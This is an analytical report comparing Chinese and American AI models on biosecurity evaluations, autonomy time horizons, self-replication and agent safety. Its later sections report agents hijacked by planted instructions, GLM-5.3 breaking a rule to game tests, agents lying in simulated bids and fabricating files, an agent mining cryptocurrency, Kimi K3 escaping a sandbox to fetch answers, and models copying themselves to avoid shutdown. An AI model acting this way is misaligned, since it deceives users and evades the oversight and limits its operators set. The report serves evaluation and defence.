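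The leading Chinese models now score well above human experts on the knowledge tests, and they refuse only a minority of high-risk biology questions. But no published trial appears to compare people using a Chinese model with people who have only the internet.

### What the models know about biology

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped to develop its 322 questions. The questions cover practical problems in laboratory work with viruses and were written to be hard to answer with a web search.

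Each question lists between four and ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. A question with six statements, for example, has 64 possible answers.

Human experts scored only about 22% on questions from their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

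That low score partly reflects the strict marking. If judgements were independent, an expert who judged 78% of statements correctly would get all six statements in a question right about 22% of the time (0.78^6), and a model with 91% accuracy would do so about 57% of the time. A large gap in VCT scores can therefore come from a smaller gap in accuracy on each statement.

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) writes that DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on the text-only questions and humans averaged 22.6%, citing the paper that introduced the test for both figures. Remler concludes that R1 can troubleshoot laboratory procedures better than trained virologists, which goes further than the score supports. R1 got more than 60% of the questions wrong, and picking true statements from a list is easier than working out why a real experiment failed.

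Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the most complete results for 2026 models. Reflection AI is an American company that competes with the Chinese developers, and Beam is its first open-weight model. The company ran Beam and 12 other open models three times each on the 107 text-only questions in a new version of the VCT. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, and Kimi K3 and its predecessor K2.6 each scored about 50%. Experts scored 21% on the same questions.

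With 107 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test can't reliably rank GLM-5.2 above Kimi K3. It does show that all these models score well above the experts, and they probably also know more than R1 did. The two versions of the test contain different questions, but experts found them about equally hard.

Chinese models did similarly well on SecureBio's other tests.

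| Test | Subject | Questions | Experts | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 2026 version | Practical virology | 107 | 21% | GLM-5.2, 56% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 100 | 31% | GLM-5.2, 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory biology | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3, 59% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3, 48% |

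These results also help fill the gap in the evidence on Alibaba's models. Qwen3.8-Max scored 60% on the pathogen test and 59% on the molecular biology test, about level with the best Chinese model on each. Qwen is well behind GLM-5.3 at building software exploits, but it does not seem to lag in biology.

Reflection AI has an interest in high scores for the Chinese models, because it justified releasing Beam by arguing that the model adds little to the danger from open models already available. But three of the four tests use fixed answers, which leave little room for biased marking. The World-Class Biology scores are more open to doubt, because two of the three AI models that graded the written answers were GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Kimi K3's lead on that test could partly reflect a grader giving higher marks to answers like its own.

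### Agent tasks and chemistry

Written questions don't show whether a model can carry out a long piece of work, so Reflection AI also ran two tasks from SecureBio's agent benchmark, in which models use software tools to work on DNA sequences. In one task, a model designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together, which is routine in legitimate research. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on every scored attempt.

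People without training find this work much harder. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, novices averaged 17% on a version of the task using only the internet and 78% with help from AI models. The agent results suggest that a novice might now be able to hand the whole task to an agent.

The other task tests whether a model can disguise a sequence from the screening software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Kimi K3 had the highest average score of the 13 models, at 46%. This is worrying because screening is one of the few checks that don't depend on the model's developer. But the result is uncertain because the test has only ten sequences, AI models did the grading, and nobody submitted an order to a real supplier, whose screening may be better than the software in the test.

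Both tasks measure general language models. They don't cover specialised biological design tools, which generate new proteins or genetic sequences directly.

There is much less evidence on chemistry. Reflection AI used the chemistry section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 408 public multiple-choice questions related to chemical weapons. Its writers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish. GLM-5.3 scored 78%, GLM-5.2 just under 78% and Kimi K3 77%, so the three were effectively tied. Random guessing would give 25%.

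These chemistry scores may understate the models' abilities, because the test compares how likely a model is to give each of the four answer letters without reasoning first, and these models perform best when they reason at length. The scores could also be too high, because the questions are public and some may have been in the training data. Reflection AI gives no human score for the chemistry section, so it is unclear whether 78% is the level of a professional chemist or of a good student.

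### Whether the models answer

The earliest public claim about a Chinese model and biological weapons came from a competitor. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models would produce information about bioweapons. The model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", according to TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025).

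All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance* reports that Amodei named neither the DeepSeek model nor the test method, and that neither company answered TechCrunch's questions. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any data from the test since. Amodei also supported strict controls on chip exports to China, and a frightening result helped his case for them.

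The claim is still plausible. A few days earlier, Cisco's researchers got R1 to comply with all 50 of their harmful requests, although they used jailbreaks and didn't test bioweapons. But without the questions, the number of attempts or the other models' scores, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much worse DeepSeek was.

CAISI published a limited comparison in which it gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions, both directly and inside public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, as they had with hacking requests.

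The benchmark grades compliance and detail without checking accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer counts against a model as much as a correct one. CAISI doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't judge small differences in the results. As in the hacking tests, the American models' results also reflect their filters.

Reflection AI's results provide a better comparison of training because it tested only open-weight models. It used BioTIER, a SecureBio benchmark with 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 61% of the high-risk requests, while none of the eight Chinese models refused more than 36%.

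The extra caution seems to have had little effect on harmless questions, because every model answered at least 97% of them. But this figure understates the effect on professionals, because BioTIER counts 149 questions about legitimate but exploitable research among those a model should refuse, and a working virologist might need answers to some of them. Low refusal rates aren't unique to Chinese models, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model, also refused no more than 36%.

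In a study by Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every plain request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, which appears to conflict with the BioTIER result. The difference is probably due to how the requests were worded. V4 seems to refuse requests that sound like terrorism but answer many dangerous questions that sound like science, much as GLM-5.2 does with hacking. The FAR.AI researchers also used DeepSeek's own service, which may have had filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

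GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. SaferAI judged the model to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology, according to The Next Web. This assessment is consistent with the high knowledge scores.

Refusal rates can also change sharply from one model to the next. Remler cites figures from Concordia AI's monitoring platform showing that some Chinese developers' biology refusal rates collapsed when they introduced reasoning models and later recovered. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also covers biological and chemical risks.

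### A trial with Kimi K3

Remler complained in June 2026 that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons consistently leave out Chinese models. In November, Reflection AI published a small trial that included one. The trial recruited 20 people with no scientific training and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used the Chinese model, Kimi K3, and ten used a version of Beam from shortly before its launch, without knowing which model they had. Each person had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus, using only the model.

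An expert then marked the plans against 14 criteria. Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users averaged 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group that used only the internet. If people with ordinary search engines would also have scored zero, Kimi K3 may have given two of its ten users real help. If search-engine users would have done better than the Kimi K3 group, the model may have held people back. The trial compares the two models with each other, which is useful for deciding whether to release Beam but doesn't measure uplift.

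The averages are also a poor measure of the danger. The typical user made no progress, but the risk of misuse depends more on how often a user does as well as the one who scored 56. One success in ten is too little data to estimate that rate reliably, as it was on the cyber range. The user who scored 56 may have been unusually good at questioning the model, or just lucky.

A high mark wouldn't prove that a plan works. The designers left several key steps out of the marking scheme so that the scheme would not be dangerous, and nobody tested any of the plans in a laboratory.

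### Does a high score mean real help?

People involved in creating the VCT argue that high scores are already cause for alarm. According to AI Frontiers, only a few hundred virologists come from the top programmes, and so far none of them has wanted to start a pandemic. If AI models give comparable skills to hundreds of millions of people, somebody with bad intentions is far more likely to have them. The VCT is meant to be especially good evidence of such skills because it tests practical know-how that textbooks leave out.

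Sceptics reply that someone who reads the right answer may still be unable to do the work. Laboratory skill is partly tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't easily write it down. An attacker also needs equipment and materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with OpenAI's o1, calls practical ability the missing link, since earlier studies mostly asked people to write plans. Another objection is that much of the relevant information is already public, so a model may only repeat what a patient person could find.

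Two studies published in February 2026 test these arguments directly, though with American models from around mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks to complete on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. On the VCT, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, above the experts' 22%.

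This is strong evidence that test scores are meaningful. People with no background in biology could extract and use much of the models' knowledge, although the best models usually did better alone. The safeguards rarely seemed to hinder participants, since about 90% of those with AI showed no sign of difficulty with them. The safeguards may have worked more often than this suggests, because the researchers looked for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote, and some may not have mentioned a refusal.

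A result from a long virology task supports the argument about public information. Researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the group with only the internet scored 58% while the group with AI scored 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. AI may therefore help mostly by finding and explaining the right source, and add little once somebody has it. The task had flaws, including a missing instruction, so the result isn't conclusive.

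In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that model the process of making a virus.

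Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Participants had to find their own methods, so the AI group should have done clearly better if lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle. Models often gave wrong answers when people had to choose specific materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible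 range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. Models from 2025 greatly improved novices' written answers but helped much less with lab work, so a high VCT score is good evidence that a model can supply expert knowledge but weak evidence that an untrained person could use it to make a weapon.

That conclusion may not hold for the newest Chinese models, which score higher on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. When Zhang and colleagues tested models without human users, the models averaged 41%. In Reflection AI's tests of 2026 models, no model scored below 48% and the best Chinese ones scored about 60%. The questions weren't identical, but a difference this large probably reflects real progress. A model that makes fewer mistakes about materials might remove one of the obstacles that held back participants in the laboratory trial.

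The trials also involved novices, whereas someone with a biology degree and some laboratory experience already has part of the tacit skill and might gain more from expert advice. Remler notes that R1's virology skills alone may matter little to the Chinese state, which has plenty of scientists, and that the possible benefit to smaller authoritarian states needs more study.

Open weights make it harder to justify waiting for better evidence, because nobody could recall GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 if a trial later showed that they gave dangerous help. In Lawfare, a researcher who led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI argues that developers can no longer rely on models being too weak to cause extreme harm, and asks what would happen if a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available.

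## Autonomy and the length of tasks models can finish

How much a dangerous model helps someone depends partly on how much of the work it can do on its own. The non-profit METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time. The Chinese models that METR tested in 2025 were three to eight months behind American ones on this measure, except for two older Qwen models, which were much further behind.

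### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts the same tasks several times, with tools, and METR fits a curve of its success against the logarithm of task length:

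p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, p is the probability that the model completes it, and h is the model's time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same logistic function that CAISI uses to compare models. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is one half.

For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 per doubling would complete one-hour tasks only half the time. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model would succeed with probability σ(−1.2), or about 23%. It would succeed on a 15-minute task about 77% of the time, and would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

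The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the model runs. METR notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR timed people who were new to each project, so someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi in 2025

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (March 2025) placed R1 slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview and roughly level with the best models of September 2024. That June, METR published time horizons for six DeepSeek and Qwen models, after running each one eight times on 131 longer tasks and adding a set of very short ones. Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November. Its figures below come from a commenter under *How far behind are open models*, who gives no error range. The lag is measured back to the American model with the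 closest horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in minutes (error range) | 80% horizon in minutes | Closest earlier US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 (1–5) | 0.4 | Below GPT-4 | More than 14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sept 2024 | 5 (2–11) | 0.9 | GPT-4 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 18 (9–35) | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | 27 (14–51) | 4 | o1-preview, updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3–4 |
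| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 (11–42) | 5 | o1-preview | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 (13–64) | 4 | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 58 | 15 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 |

The error ranges are wide. Taken literally, R1-0528's range would allow a lag of three months to about a year. The true uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller, because the ranges account for the chance that METR chose unusually easy or hard tasks, which matters less when comparing models that were given mostly the same tasks.

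R1-0528 had the longest 50% horizon of the DeepSeek models but the shortest 80% horizon. Its two horizons imply a β of about 0.45, compared with 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer. It sometimes finished long tasks but also failed many short ones. Its 80% horizon was slightly shorter than that of o1-preview, which was then more than eight months old. But the differences among the DeepSeek models are well within the margins of error, so they don't establish that the May update made R1 less reliable.

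Differences between short horizons may also exaggerate differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. The re-analysis found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nearly all the DeepSeek and Qwen horizons are in this flat region. Qwen2.5-72B was probably closer to DeepSeek-V3 in ability than their horizons of 5 and 18 minutes suggest, and K2 Thinking's rise to 58 minutes was probably a bigger improvement than it looks.

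When K2 Thinking came out, the leading American model in METR's results was GPT-5, with a horizon of 138 minutes on the same version of the tests, 2.4 times as long as K2 Thinking's. METR's estimates of the leading horizon's doubling time range from 109 days, for models since 2024, to 196 days, for models since 2019. At those rates, K2 Thinking was between four and a half and eight months behind. Matching it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead gives a lag of slightly more than eight months.

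A user can partly make up for a shorter horizon by running the model more than once. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* calculates that for most of its pairs of Chinese and American models, two independent attempts by the Chinese model would match one by the American model. An exception was K2 Thinking, which would need four attempts to match Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes, and the curve gives K2 Thinking about a 16% chance of finishing a task that long, which four attempts would raise to 50%.

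These figures are too optimistic because attempts aren't independent. METR found that on tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the last group. The user must also be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy for an exploit and much harder for a research plan.

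### The missing models of 2026

METR's public log of time horizons, which runs to May 2026, has no Chinese model after K2 Thinking. In January METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 earlier models. None of the 14 was Chinese. METR left out some of the others because they were no longer available or had been far from the frontier when released.

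METR says it doesn't measure every model because its capacity is limited, a measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and it prioritizes evaluations used to assess risks from autonomy. It hasn't given a reason specific to Chinese models, and it has also skipped American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Open models take extra work because METR has to find a hosting company that runs them correctly and keeps no record of its private tasks.

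Even a new measurement might not show how large the gap between American and Chinese models is. When METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in May, it added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. If the best American model finishes nearly all the tasks, the score can show that a Chinese model is behind but not by how much.

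For 2026 models, the nearest substitute is the study of hacking tasks in which Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind closed models. A rough estimate for GLM-5.2 is also possible. On UK AISI's simulated company network, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, whose horizon on METR's newer tasks is 320 minutes (range 170 to 729). If the two models are also comparable at long software tasks, GLM-5.2's horizon would be around five hours. This estimate is very uncertain because one network attack is a narrow basis for comparison.

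### What could distort the figures

An agent program that suits one model may lower another's performance. METR ran the DeepSeek and Qwen models in its own agent, Triframe, slightly adjusted for each, and spent about one workday per model trying to get good performance. It had spent longer on some earlier models. When METR later moved to different testing software, horizons on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o and from 94 to 78 minutes for o3. A poorly matched agent could therefore plausibly account for a month or two of the measured lag.

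Hosting problems could also make Chinese models look weaker than they are. METR reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies. An unreliable connection kept METR from giving Qwen2.5-72B a larger token budget. METR expected that more tokens would not have helped the other five models much. Some hosts may also have run degraded copies of the models.

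METR used an AI monitor to flag suspicious runs and gave cheating attempts a score of zero. It found 15 attempts by R1-0528 in 1,048 runs, and between two and ten by each of the other five models. Most involved writing in the answers that the tests expected or altering the tests. None of the attempts earned full marks, so the horizons would hardly have changed if METR had kept their original scores. The monitor may have missed some attempts, however, and METR says its set-up can't reliably catch a model that deliberately underperforms.

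Leaked tasks are probably a smaller problem than on public benchmarks, because METR keeps some of its tasks private.

The human times are another weak point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, and that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by as much as a quarter. These problems matter less for comparing countries, because an error in the human times shifts Chinese and American horizons together. Even if K2 Thinking's 58-minute horizon were really 30 minutes or two hours, the model would still be roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

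### Can a model copy itself?

A model with a long time horizon may still be unable to keep itself running against its operators' wishes. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai directly tested one part of that ability, self-replication, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B an agent program with tools for running commands on a computer. They told each model to replicate itself, and counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in 90% of trials and Llama in 50%.

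The result is good evidence that both Qwen and Llama could copy themselves, but with only ten trials per model, it is weak evidence that Qwen was better at it. The researchers also described cases in which a model copied itself to avoid being shut down, or passed on the instruction so that each copy would make another.

In March 2025 the Fudan group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. It found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. More capable models generally did better. The group also reported cases of a system copying itself without explicit instruction.

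The main objection is that the task was easy. The weights were already on a machine that the model controlled, and nobody was trying to stop it. Copying files and starting a program are routine work for a technician. METR's results support this objection, since Qwen2.5-72B had a horizon of only five minutes. METR's fitted curve for the model gives a 90% success rate only for tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. Either copying was unusually easy for its length, or the agent program gave Qwen a lot of help.

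Critics also point out that in the main experiment the researchers asked the model to copy itself. This is a fair objection to using the 90% figure as evidence that Qwen wants to survive, but a weaker one to the claim about capability, because a malicious user could give the same instruction.

The Fudan test left out the harder part of replication. A model spreading by itself would have to break into or rent other computers, move hundreds of gigabytes unnoticed, and pay for or steal the electricity and hardware. For an open-weight model, copying the files is the least important step, because anyone can already download them. The later success of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in simulated network attacks is therefore more relevant to this danger than the Fudan result, although neither model was trying to install itself on the machines it took over.

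### Doing AI research

Testers also examine whether models can do AI research, because a model that can improve other models could speed up the development of every dangerous ability. METR tests this with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems. PulseAugur's *METR*, an AI-written digest of METR's reports, says that R1 performs about as well as GPT-4o on these problems, behind other frontier models, and that DeepSeek-V3 performs about as well as Claude 3 Opus.

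GPT-4o came out eight months before R1, and Claude 3 Opus came out nearly ten months before V3. On METR's general tasks, R1 was only about four months behind. DeepSeek's models therefore seem to have lagged about twice as far in AI research as in general autonomous work in early 2025, though this is tentative because RE-Bench has few problems.

We can infer little from those results about the models of late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. There is little comparably detailed public evidence on the research ability of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

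### Whether autonomy lags further than benchmark scores

Chinese models released in 2025 probably lagged further behind on time horizons than on public benchmarks. When CAISI tested K2 Thinking, it slightly outscored GPT-5, then three months old, on a set of mathematics problems, but its time horizon only matched that of a model then eight months old. *How far behind are open models*, which counts METR's horizons among its private benchmarks, finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The figures are much the same for Chinese models alone. It also finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since, which fits the horizons in the table.

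That comparison doesn't show whether Chinese models are worse at long tasks in particular or at any test whose questions their developers haven't seen. GLM-5.2's hacking results favour the first explanation, since it was further behind on a whole network attack than on short tasks. GLM-5's lag on hacking tasks is closer to the ordinary benchmark lag.

Newer models may have narrowed the difference. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's latest model matched an American one within 93 days on one index, though it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another. If autonomy still trails by the two to four extra months seen in 2025, K3.1 Pro would be five to seven months behind that American model's makers on long tasks. Nobody can check this until someone measures K3.1 Pro's time horizon.

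## Agents that are hijacked, break rules or deceive

The longer an agent works without supervision, the more it matters whose instructions it follows. An outsider can hijack an agent and use it against its user by planting instructions in something it reads. An agent can also break its user's rules or hide that it failed without any outsider's involvement. Chinese models vary widely in how easily outsiders can hijack them. Testers have found rule-breaking and deception in both Chinese and American models, and the most serious incidents on record involve American ones.

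### Hijacking by outsiders

CAISI tests for hijacking with HijackEval, a private benchmark that simulates an office workspace. The agent has tools for handling invented emails, calendar events and documents, one of which contains an attacker's hidden instructions. CAISI then checks whether the agent carried out some or all of the attacker's task. Training models to refuse harmful requests is only a partial defence, because an instruction to forward a file can be harmless or harmful depending on who gave it.

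In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details.

The ratio limits the possible rates but doesn't determine them. R1-0528's rate can't have been above 100%, so if CAISI divided one average by the other, the American models' average was at most about 8%. Rates of 1% and 12% would fit the same ratio as 8% and 96% but be much less alarming.

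GLM-5.2 did much better at resisting hijacking in 2026. CAISI collected 31 hijacking attacks from public sources and combined four attacker tasks with three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents). For each model and each of the 12 combinations, it picked the attack that worked best on practice scenarios, then used it on new ones. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

Developers can train their models to resist published attacks, just as they can with public jailbreaks, so CAISI's second test is more informative. In it, an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, and CAISI tracked how the success rate of the best attack rose as the system tried more candidates. The system had to try more candidates to find an effective attack on GLM-5.2 than on the other open-weight models, but fewer than on the closed American ones.

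That test covered only one attacker task in one hiding place, with five runs of the search, so the ranking might change with other tasks. Some of the American models' extra resistance may come from their system-level safeguards, and a company running GLM-5.2 could add its own filters. Z.ai hadn't published any agent security results.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest, hosted by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models weren't consistently more robust. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true.

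An attacker can download an open model such as GLM-5.2 and search for a working attack without any company watching. The attack should then work on other unaltered copies that run without extra filters, but it is less likely to work on closed models that resist attacks better.

CAISI's results are a good reason not to treat Chinese models as one class. Its 2025 evaluation included only one Chinese company, DeepSeek. In 2026, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking better than DeepSeek V4, which was only two months older, so age alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

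Weak defences aren't unique to Chinese models either. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 94.3% success rate for hijacking attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American company Nvidia, apparently with the attacker allowed 15 attempts.

### Breaking an explicit rule

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 would obey an instruction not to output code reproduced from memory. The model repeatedly copied remembered code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers, according to Pogorelec. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards by getting around the conditions that make the result meaningful.

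In Irregular's flaw-finding tests, by contrast, no rule forbade the use of remembered code. Press accounts of the forbidden copying don't report how often it happened or how other models compared. The copying shows that GLM-5.3 can't be relied on to follow such a rule, but not that it is worse than its American rivals.

The cause is also uncertain. A model may be unable to distinguish code it remembers from code it is composing, which would make the instruction hard to obey. In that case, the failure would be weak evidence of whether GLM-5.3 would obey a rule against, say, changing a customer database. A company would have more reason to worry if the model recognised the code and used it anyway.

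Irregular recommends testing how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and monitoring its reasoning and actions as well as its answers. It also warns that rewarding such answers during training could reinforce the habit.

### Deception and concealed failure

*China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) is the broadest survey of this behaviour. For it, the news agency Reuters examined more than 200 documents, from university papers to technical reports, and identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents built on Chinese models deceived, copied themselves or tested the limits set for them. Most were controlled experiments, and many were designed to provoke failures. People outside China built some of the agents.

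Twenty studies are enough to show that the behaviour isn't one laboratory's mistake, but not how common it is in everyday use. This is because researchers trying to provoke deception will find more of it than ordinary users would, and studies that find nothing get less attention.

In March 2026, researchers from 360 AI Security Lab, Beihang University, Peking University and the University of Nottingham's Ningbo campus had AI agents compete for customer contracts in a simulation. They told each agent what its product could do and what the customer required, then asked it to bid. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88% with Moonshot's Kimi K2. The American models in the experiment produced similar results.

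The agents had the correct information about their own products, so a lack of information doesn't explain their false claims. But counting sessions with at least one false claim may make the problem look more pervasive than it is. If an agent makes ten claims in a session and each has a 19% chance of being false, about 88% of sessions will contain at least one false claim. That would still be a serious fault in a salesperson, even though about four in five claims would be true.

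When the researchers let the agents learn from earlier rounds and bid again, deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. A 20-point rise from 84% or 88% would exceed 100%, so this figure probably measures something else, such as the share of claims that were false. The increase is still worrying because it suggests that experience made the agents less honest. The setting is realistic, as Chinese government guidance issued in May lists bidding and tendering among possible uses for agents.

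In another study, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology examined what agents do when they can't complete a task. They gave 11 agents, built on Chinese and American models, problems such as broken tools and missing files. Some agents guessed at answers, substituted other sources, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. The researchers released the study in December 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

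This differs from ordinary hallucination, in which a model states something false without any sign that it has the facts. 黃 (2026) explains in *跟美國模型一起學壞？* that these agents had enough information to determine that the task had failed or couldn't be done as requested. That doesn't prove they intended to deceive, since a model that has learned always to produce a finished file might behave the same way. For the user, though, a fabricated file is worse than an error message, because nothing prompts them to check it.

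The tender experiment and the study of failed tasks both found the same behaviour in models from the two countries, so they are good evidence of a general weakness in current agents rather than one specific to Chinese models.

The Reuters review also includes an agent called ROME, from researchers linked to Alibaba. In a case from March 2026, ROME connected an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. 黃 reports that security systems detected and stopped the activity. ROME's behaviour is more troubling than a false sales claim because it used real resources for a purpose unrelated to its work. The case also shows the value of monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its actions.

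### The Kimi K3 sandbox incident

In August 2026, the American company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox during a test of the model's cybersecurity skills. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. K3 found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and downloaded the benchmark's solutions instead of solving the problems, according to Forkast. It didn't attack any outside system.

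Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, acknowledged "a leak in the sandbox" but argued that K3's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails than other advanced models have. Frontier had used the default sandbox settings in UK AISI's Inspect software. According to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), UK AISI called Frontier's claims about the software "inaccurate and irresponsible". It said that users have to configure Inspect for their own needs and that it publishes detailed guidance on doing so.

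The sandbox was software that anyone can download, and a private company was running it. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) makes the incident sound more dramatic by describing the sandbox as a British government testing environment, which could suggest that K3 had broken out of a government facility.

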